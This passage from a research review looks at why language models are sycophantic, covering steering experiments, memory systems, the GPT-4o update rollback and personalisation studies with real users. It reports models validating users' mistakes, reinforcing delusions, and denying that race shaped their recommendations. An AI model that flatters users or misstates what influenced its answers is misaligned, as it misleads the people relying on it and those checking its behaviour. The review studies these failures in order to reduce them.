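| Seeks an objective view | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The models assumed that people wanted both information and comfort, and for personal advice they rated the wish for information well above the wish for validation. These scores complicate the idea that models mistake a request for information for a request for comfort. If the models err, it may be in how they balance the two in their answers.

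The datasets also don't record what the writers wanted. To check the open descriptions, the researchers asked online workers to pick the best of a model's first, fifth and tenth most likely interpretations for each of 90 messages. The workers chose the first more than 40% of the time, versus 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The assumptions are therefore plausible to outside readers, who may misread the writer in the same way.

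Models that assumed the user wanted emotional support tended to write more comforting answers, with an average correlation of 0.62. However, asking models to state their assumptions sometimes made their answers more sycophantic, so the method may partly create the effect it measures.

### Changing the assumption inside the model

To test whether the assumptions cause sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Neplenbroek and colleagues had used probes to read a user's presumed identity, but these probes read the user's presumed intentions. For each message, the researchers averaged the model's activations at one layer into a single vector, h̄. The probe then predicts the score of an assumption:

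predicted score = v · h̄ + b

Here v is a direction in the model's activations and b is a constant. The researchers fitted both to scores from GPT-4o, Gemini or a Llama model. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one. The wish for emotional support was the easiest to predict.

They then steered the models along this direction, where h stands for the activations:

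h_steered = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. The researchers tried values from −4 to 4. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness (vague suggestions instead of clear statements) and framing (accepting the user's premise without challenge).

When the researchers weakened the assumptions they had linked to sycophancy, such as the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, the models' answers generally became less validating and more direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help also reduced validation and made the models slightly more likely to challenge the user's premise.

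Steering the assumptions lowered answer quality, as scored by a reward model, by about 10% at most within the tested range. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy ratings reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered quality scores by more than 50% in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that sycophancy depends on the assumptions. The quality scores are an imperfect check, because reward models can favour agreeable answers.

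Strengthening one assumption, "objectivity-seeking," had the opposite effect and made answers more indirect, possibly because less objective answers are more opinionated and therefore more direct. The researchers left this assumption out of their combined results after discovering the reversal, so those results fit the original hypothesis better than they would have with it included.

The steering results show that these directions affect the answers, but not that they work by changing what the model infers about the user. The direction for emotional support might simply make the writing warmer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have picked up related features of language. When they asked the steered models to state their assumptions again, the stated assumptions shifted steadily in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes on the larger model and only 15 of 36 on the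 smaller one.

The improvement may also matter less to someone who wants an honest assessment. Steering changed the comforting tone most reliably, but had only a small effect on whether the model challenged the user's premise. None of the three ratings measures whether the model told Reddit users they were in the wrong when they were.

Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy. Strengthening objectivity-seeking even tended to increase it. Effects on the cancer questions were also small, perhaps because a model can't correct a medical myth if it lacks the necessary knowledge.

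### What people expect from a person and from an AI

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned their assumptions from conversations between people. Someone who asks a friend "Did I mess up?" often wants support, but may want information when asking an AI.

They tested the part of this explanation that concerns people with 50 Reddit posts and 48 questions that GPT-4o wrote to hint at a wish for reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?" Online workers chose among informational support, reassurance or encouragement, and emotional support. The table shows how often the workers chose either of the last two.

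| Questions | Question put to a person | Question put to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 written to seek reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| 50 Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

The two columns come from different questions. For the first, participants chose the kind of support "the asker" was mainly seeking. For the second, they imagined asking an AI and chose the kind they would mainly expect. People may expect facts from an AI because they think it is bad at comforting, even if they would like comfort. They may also judge a stranger's motives differently from their own. Some of the gap could therefore come from the wording. The sets of questions are also small.

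In a further test, annotators inferred what the writer of each of 90 messages wanted. The question was the same in both conditions, but the researchers described the texts either simply as messages or as messages to an AI. Annotators saw a stronger wish for information and practical help in texts described as messages to an AI, which makes it more likely that the gap is real. But they rated each wish separately, so a stronger wish for information need not mean a weaker wish for reassurance.

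Even in the original test, 58% of people expected support from an AI when the question hinted at a wish for reassurance. An assistant that always gave reassurance on these questions would meet the majority's expectations but fail the other 42%.

The evidence that models carry over norms from human conversation is indirect. The models gave these questions high scores for validation-seeking, but a score from 0 to 1 is not comparable with the share of people who choose an option. A second measure, the share of questions on which the assumptions linked to sycophancy outscored the others, gave a similar result. But every prompt described the exchange as between a human and an AI assistant. A better test would change only the recipient and check whether the models' scores stay the same while people's judgements change. The researchers also tested only post-trained models, so they can't tell whether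 the assumptions came from human conversations in pretraining or from raters in post-training.

### Treating the user as a reliable source

A model can understand that a user wants the truth and still agree with their mistake. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance*, found that models assume by default that the user is a reliable source, and that prompts which weaken this assumption reduce sycophancy. The model's error is about what the user knows, not what they want. In terms of Bayes' rule, it treats the user's claim as stronger evidence than it is. However, *BASIL* (2025) points out that changing an answer after the user gives an opinion may be a rational response to new evidence.

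In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made it. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's, whereas a model mainly seeking the user's approval would have switched to the user's.

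The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief influenced the models about equally in both conditions. This counts against approval-seeking as the main cause of factual sycophancy. It also counts against the explanation that the models were trying to reassure the user, who in one condition would never see the answer. But in both conditions the researchers had also told the models that their score depended only on correctness, which may already have reduced any tendency to please. A habit learned from ratings could also persist regardless of who reads the answer.

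If sycophancy is partly excessive updating, reducing it could make a model too resistant to correction. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, although the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. Prompts designed to reduce deference to the user also made models less responsive to other sources. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models made them less responsive to reliable corrections too.

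This trade-off could matter for people with unusual wishes, who need the assistant to revise its first guess when they explain what they want. The experiments tested only factual claims, so it is unclear whether a model that resists false claims about the world also resists true statements about the user.

### Memory and longer conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether models become more agreeable when they know more about the user. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas based on Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

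Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile summarising that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
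| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Better knowledge of the user doesn't seem to explain the increase. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For the two models tested on this, agreement did not depend significantly on how accurately they had inferred the student's personality. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the models may have taken this as a request to be agreeable. PRISK found that personal profiles also led models to leave out useful options.

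In political explanations, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini reflected the students' views more closely when they had the conversation history only if they had inferred those views accurately. This is more like goal inference, because the model uses what it has learned about the person. But someone with firm political views may still want an explanation that doesn't share them.

A memory system can also lose the part of a conversation that corrected the user. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked models related questions. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the user's belief favoured. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, a commercial memory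 system. With two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% with the full conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems.

Mem0's notes mostly left out the assistant's objections. Across the models, the sycophancy rate with Mem0 on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant in the earlier conversation had supported the user's mistaken belief and 42.1% when it had criticised that belief. If the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. When the user's belief was correct, notes from the memory systems turned 72% to 87% of wrong moral answers into right ones. The main problem therefore seems to be that the model treats whatever the notes attribute to the user as true. On moral questions, it might also interpret a stored principle as a request to judge by that principle.

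*PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when a stored belief influences an answer that should be neutral and factual. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants rely on old beliefs when a new task calls for factual evidence or updated information. In both cases, the user may have said nothing in the current conversation that invites agreement.

There is less evidence on very long conversations. Cheng and colleagues examined eight transcripts of more than 500 turns each, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm after chatbots reinforced their delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to assumptions linked to sycophancy, such as that the user wanted company or belonging, while Llama's scores fell. The users may have wanted more support as their condition worsened, so the rising scores don't prove that the models' assumptions were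 wrong. In 180 simulated conversations, scores for emotional support and belonging also rose, but scores for validation-seeking did not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

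OpenAI had combined several changes that looked useful separately, including new uses of memory and the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

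This account fits the explanation based on ratings better than the explanation that the model misread the user's goal. The thumbs ratings also came from the people who had written the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expect to be worse. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the effect of each, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

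OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. User ratings are least reliable when people wanted an assessment but received reassurance, because they have no reason to give the answer a thumbs-down unless they realise it is too kind.

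## Studies with real users, and whether they can correct the guess

Any wrong guess about what a person wants can go unnoticed, just as someone can mistake comfort for a frank opinion. For an assistant's assumption to override a person quietly, four things have to happen:

1. The assistant guesses wrongly what the person wants.
2. It acts on that guess.
3. It does not tell the person about the guess.
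4. The person cannot tell from the answer what the assistant left out.

If any of these steps does not happen, the person either gets what they wanted or has a chance to object. Experiments with simulated users can test the first three, because the experimenter knows what each user wants and can read everything the assistant writes. The fourth depends on what people notice, so testing it needs real people.

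### When people want answers fitted to their group

For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans in spring 2025: Black women, Black men, White women and White men in equal numbers. Each participant read 20 of 60 requests and marked those for which they would want a personalised answer, one that a chatbot adapts automatically to what it knows or has inferred about them. They then chose what the chatbot should take into account: race, gender, age or other characteristics such as occupation.

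Participants' wishes depended heavily on the request. For "What should I make for dinner tonight?", 66% wanted a personalised answer, compared with 21% for two questions about Python code. Far fewer wanted answers based on their demographic group. Black participants wanted the chatbot to consider their race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White participants. Women wanted it to consider their gender for 23.0%, compared with 19.9% for men. An assistant that always adapted its answers to Black users' race would therefore go against their wishes on about five out of six questions.

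Participants also rated two worries from 0 to 10:

| Worry | Black participants | White participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues call this a double bind. A Black user who turns personalisation on risks being stereotyped, and one who turns it off may get an answer that suits somebody else. The survey's wording may have increased the worry about generic answers, because participants read that internet users tend to be wealthy, educated, and Asian or White, and that generic answers might suit this "mainstream user". The question about stereotypes had no such introduction, so the gap in responses to it is stronger evidence.

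No simple rule for when a chatbot should personalise would satisfy everyone. When participants wrote their own instructions, 22% excluded work and 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Many of the other instructions were too vague to follow.

### What chatbots did on people's own accounts

OpenAI's 2024 study of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, identified the user's name as a possible route to demographic discrimination and listed the tasks people use the chatbot for. Wang and colleagues took 46 of their 60 survey topics from that list. They then had 800 people paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, with personalisation switched on.

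Most differences between Black and White users, or between men and women, were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods, with slightly higher card fees and neighbourhood incomes for men.

The chatbots' main fault with food was giving different users similar suggestions. When users asked for five cuisines, ChatGPT included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of 387 people. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people and Vietnamese to one. Its dating app recommendations included mismatches on a more sensitive subject. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. It may have recommended Grindr to some of the others because the app is well known, so the recommendation does not prove that ChatGPT had guessed their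 sexual orientation.

Wang and colleagues also tested Kantharuban and colleagues' method, in which the request states the user's race. With this method, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. In the field study, ChatGPT, running on the same model, recommended the film to one of 400 people, half of whom were Black.

Wang and colleagues conclude that tests with constructed prompts can greatly exaggerate how much chatbots adapt to a user's group. But many of the real accounts may have contained no information about race, so the two methods measure different things. The field study is better evidence of what ordinary users received in 2025, though the constructed prompts remain relevant to people who state their race. ChatGPT has since gained access to users' full conversation histories, which could make group differences larger or smaller.

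Wang and colleagues report that, on most topics, the chatbot personalised its recommendations more than users wanted. They measured personalisation as the share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common answers. Random variation would also raise that share, so a high score does not mean that the chatbot had adapted to the user. Film recommendations, for example, scored above what users wanted but hardly differed between men and women, although 37% of survey participants had wanted the chatbot to consider their gender for these.

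### What real users found that simulated judges missed

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes research reports tailored to the user. It infers a profile from papers the user picks, proposes "actions" such as adding a section on metrics, and writes the report after the user edits the profile and the list of actions.

In tests with simulated users, a language model acting as judge preferred the tool's personalised actions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. In an early trial, five real users liked the two kinds about equally often. The judge was checking whether the actions matched a profile, and an action can match someone's profile without being what they want for a particular report.

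The researchers then watched 21 computer scientists use the tool for 90 minutes each. Participants were satisfied with 73% of its profile statements, actions and report content. The table shows the nine most common complaints, as a share of the complaints about each part.

| Part | Complaint | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Used terms or details that did not fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Presented something true of some papers as true of the user in general | 17.9% |
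| Profile | Presented a convention of the whole field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Drew a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Action | Would narrow the report too much | 43.8% |
| Action | Strayed from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignored part of a chosen action | 22.8% |

The earlier tests had detected none of these problems. Balepur and colleagues checked whether language models could have found them with better instructions. They gave four models the users' papers, a definition of each problem and six examples, and asked them to predict whether a user was satisfied with an item. There were two liked items for every disliked one, so always predicting satisfaction would have been right two-thirds of the time, and none of the four models did significantly better than that.

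The complaint rates apply only to this tool and to computer scientists, but the judges' failure raises doubts about a common research method. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference on language processing and found that only two had run studies with real end users.

### Which steps of a quiet override researchers have observed

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked people whether inferences about them were correct. They ran 18 people's ChatGPT histories through a tool that infers interests, habits, relationships and goals, and each person rated about 12 of the results. Participants judged 77.2% of the 215 inferences accurate and 15.8% inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. These rates may not apply to inferences in general, because participants picked half of the rated inferences for standing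 out and the tool picked the other half for being sensitive.

The mistakes were often easy to understand. The tool treated one person's single request as a continuing habit. When another participant pasted a job description into a chat, the tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about that participant. But no assistant used these inferences to answer anyone, so the study can't show what harm they would have done.

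Wang and colleagues ran a simple test of disclosure in which people asked ChatGPT whether it knew their name. When users had entered a name in its custom instructions, it said it did not know the name 39% of the time. When they had not entered one, it gave a name 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. These answers show that asking a chatbot what it knows is unreliable, but not whether the name influenced any recommendation.

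| Step | Evidence from real users | Evidence from simulated users or constructed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The guess is wrong | Monteiro and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues had people check inferences about themselves | In PersonaMem-v2, models did worse on preferences that went against stereotypes |
| The assistant acts on it | Partial: Wang and colleagues found mismatched dating apps, but the reason for them is unclear | Qiu and colleagues linked a model's assumptions to worse flight recommendations for unusual travellers |
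| It does not say so | Partial: ChatGPT often failed to acknowledge a name it had | Kantharuban and colleagues found that models denied using race when it had affected their recommendations |
| The person cannot tell what is missing | Not measured for missing options | PRISK counted useful options that disappeared, but no user looked for them |

None of these studies follows one real person through all four steps. To do so, researchers would have to record what each person wants before the assistant answers, then check whether the person notices what is missing from the answer.

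### When accepting a default looks like choosing it

An assistant that learns from users' behaviour can take a mistake the user didn't notice as evidence that it guessed correctly. Suppose a hotel assistant starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a guest wants the centre rather than quiet, and books a central hotel by default. Guests who want the centre would freely choose a central hotel three times as often as guests who want quiet. If the assistant treats the guest's acceptance of the booking as a free choice, it raises the odds to 57 to 1.

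However, people also accept a default because it is good enough or because they see no alternative. If 95% of guests who want the centre accept the booking, and so do 80% of those who want quiet, one acceptance is weak evidence. It should raise the odds that a guest wants the centre only to about 23 to 1. After three accepted bookings the odds should be 32 to 1, but the assistant puts them at 513 to 1. A guest who wants quiet would then have to pick six out-of-town hotels in a row, instead of four, before the assistant changed its guess.

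*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people accept options they would not have chosen. In its experiment, 180 participants judged an assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat. In each answer, the assistant settled three smaller matters, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but users could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

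The assistant asked half of the participants nothing about their preferences and instead picked at random between two options for each of three preferences. Each pick had a 50% chance of matching what the participant would have chosen, so only about one answer in eight should match on all three. Yet when an answer met every fixed requirement, these participants accepted it without asking for any change 61% of the time. So for roughly half of the answers that met the requirements, they probably accepted at least one option they would not have picked.

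Many of them may have had only a slight preference, and nobody had to live with the lock or the flat. The researchers also did not record what these participants would have picked, so the estimate relies on the random assignment. Even so, acceptance was clearly poor evidence of preference in this experiment. None of the studies with real users above, including this one, tested whether learning from such acceptances makes an assistant more confident in a wrong guess, so that claim relies on the calculation.

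### Asking before answering

The other half of Zheng and colleagues' participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed their answers. Every participant saw one sound answer and two that each broke a fixed requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers compared the two groups:

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
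|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers for which users requested a different option out of personal preference | 19% | 11% |

The questions helped the assistant give people what they wanted, and participants felt better understood and more satisfied, but they also checked the answers less. Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed answer when the flaw was in something they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the one thing they had not been asked about. Someone who has just told the assistant that they will install the lock themselves may see that choice in the answer and overlook the delivery date.

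Zheng and colleagues cannot tell how much of this came from the conversation and how much from a better-fitting answer. The flaws they planted also broke stated requirements, so the experiment does not show whether questions make people overlook a wrong guess about their preferences. Participants said answering the questions took little effort (2.8 out of 7). The reading and evaluation times leave out the time spent answering, so it is unclear whether asking questions saved time overall.

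Assistants have often failed to ask users what they mean. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of real conversations and found that people were three times as likely as language models to ask for or offer clarification, and 16 times as likely to make a follow-up request. Most leading models at the time also did badly on a test of when to ask, which used about 1,800 tasks from these logs.

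In a more recent study of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic found that on complex tasks the agent stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The two studies measured different things, so they do not establish a trend. An agent may also ask about a technical detail without checking its assumption about what the user wants the program to do.

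Training can reduce the number of tokens an assistant uses to clarify what a user wants. In a study with human participants, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that a trained assistant used an average of 2,698 tokens per round, compared with 5,563 for the untrained version, and produced results closer to the reference. The trained assistant's internal reasoning was shorter, but the text users saw was slightly longer. The assistant may still fail to ask about a user's unusual goal if it never considered that goal.

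### Showing people their profile and letting them edit it

A profile lets someone correct a guess once instead of answering the same question in every conversation. In 2024 Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users what a model has inferred about them and lets them change it. It reads and alters the model's internal representation of the user rather than a written memory, much as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with steering. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) says that users reported more transparency and a better experience. These reports do not establish that people found the wrong guesses or that correcting them improved later answers.

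Karny and colleagues tested a related display on 246 people. It showed how strongly a chatbot's activations expressed traits such as empathy and sycophancy, and one version updated after every message. The displays improved people's judgements of the chatbot's behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced overconfidence. But the researchers scored those judgements against the same measurements that the displays showed, so some participants may have improved just by reading the answers off the screen. The display also described the chatbot rather than the user, so participants had no profile of themselves to correct. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) finds that most interfaces to models' internals are for expert auditors, and few are for ordinary users.

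Written memories are easier to provide, but people have to know they exist. In Wang and colleagues' field study, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know about its editable list of memories, including 55% of those who had entries in it. After seeing the list, 91% said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, when they had also seen their answers to the standard questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The survey had promised to show them how to turn memory off, which may have lowered that figure.

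The list can also grow without the user's involvement. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from real ChatGPT accounts and found an explicit request to save, change or delete something in only 4% of cases. The 65 people with memories had about 32 each on average, so checking them all takes some work. Users' own statements directly supported 84% of the entries, which suggests that most were not invented. But an entry that records a remark accurately can still mislead the assistant later, for example if the assistant treats a single request as a habit. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to tell the system, "I only asked you one time."

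Balepur and colleagues give the clearest figures for how long editing takes. Generating a profile took three minutes, and participants spent about 45 minutes reviewing it. They were thinking aloud for the researchers, so ordinary users would probably be faster. Some were willing to do this because they could reuse the profile for all their later questions, but disliked explaining their needs again each time a tool asked follow-up questions.

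Correcting a user's profile may not help when the mistaken assumption is about people in general. For example, a list of facts about the user would not show that the assistant suggests Italian food to almost everyone. In Sun and colleagues' pilot, contradicted entries stayed in models' notes, which suggests that a correction should replace the old entry rather than be added alongside it.

### Offering several readings

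The assistant could also show several interpretations of a request and let the user choose. Balepur and colleagues' list of proposed actions is similar. Participants spent about five minutes per question choosing and editing actions, and many liked having this control. One said the actions let them "do what I cannot express in a perfect way". The study did not compare the list with a single clarifying question or with no choice, so it cannot show how many wrong guesses the list prevented.

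A list takes effort to read, and personalising it can make it less accurate. For three of the four models tested with simulated users, about 82% to 84% of the personalised actions were consistent with the question, compared with 92% to 94% of the generic ones. The fourth model did worse on both. The tool also offers generic actions so that the list remains useful when a question has little to do with the user's earlier work.

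The options still have to be different enough to include what an unusual user wants. Even when Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked models for replies with diverse values, many of the sets included none that expressed traditional values. Users also need time to compare the options. Someone waiting several minutes for a research report may be willing to do that first, but five minutes is a long time to take over a restaurant request.
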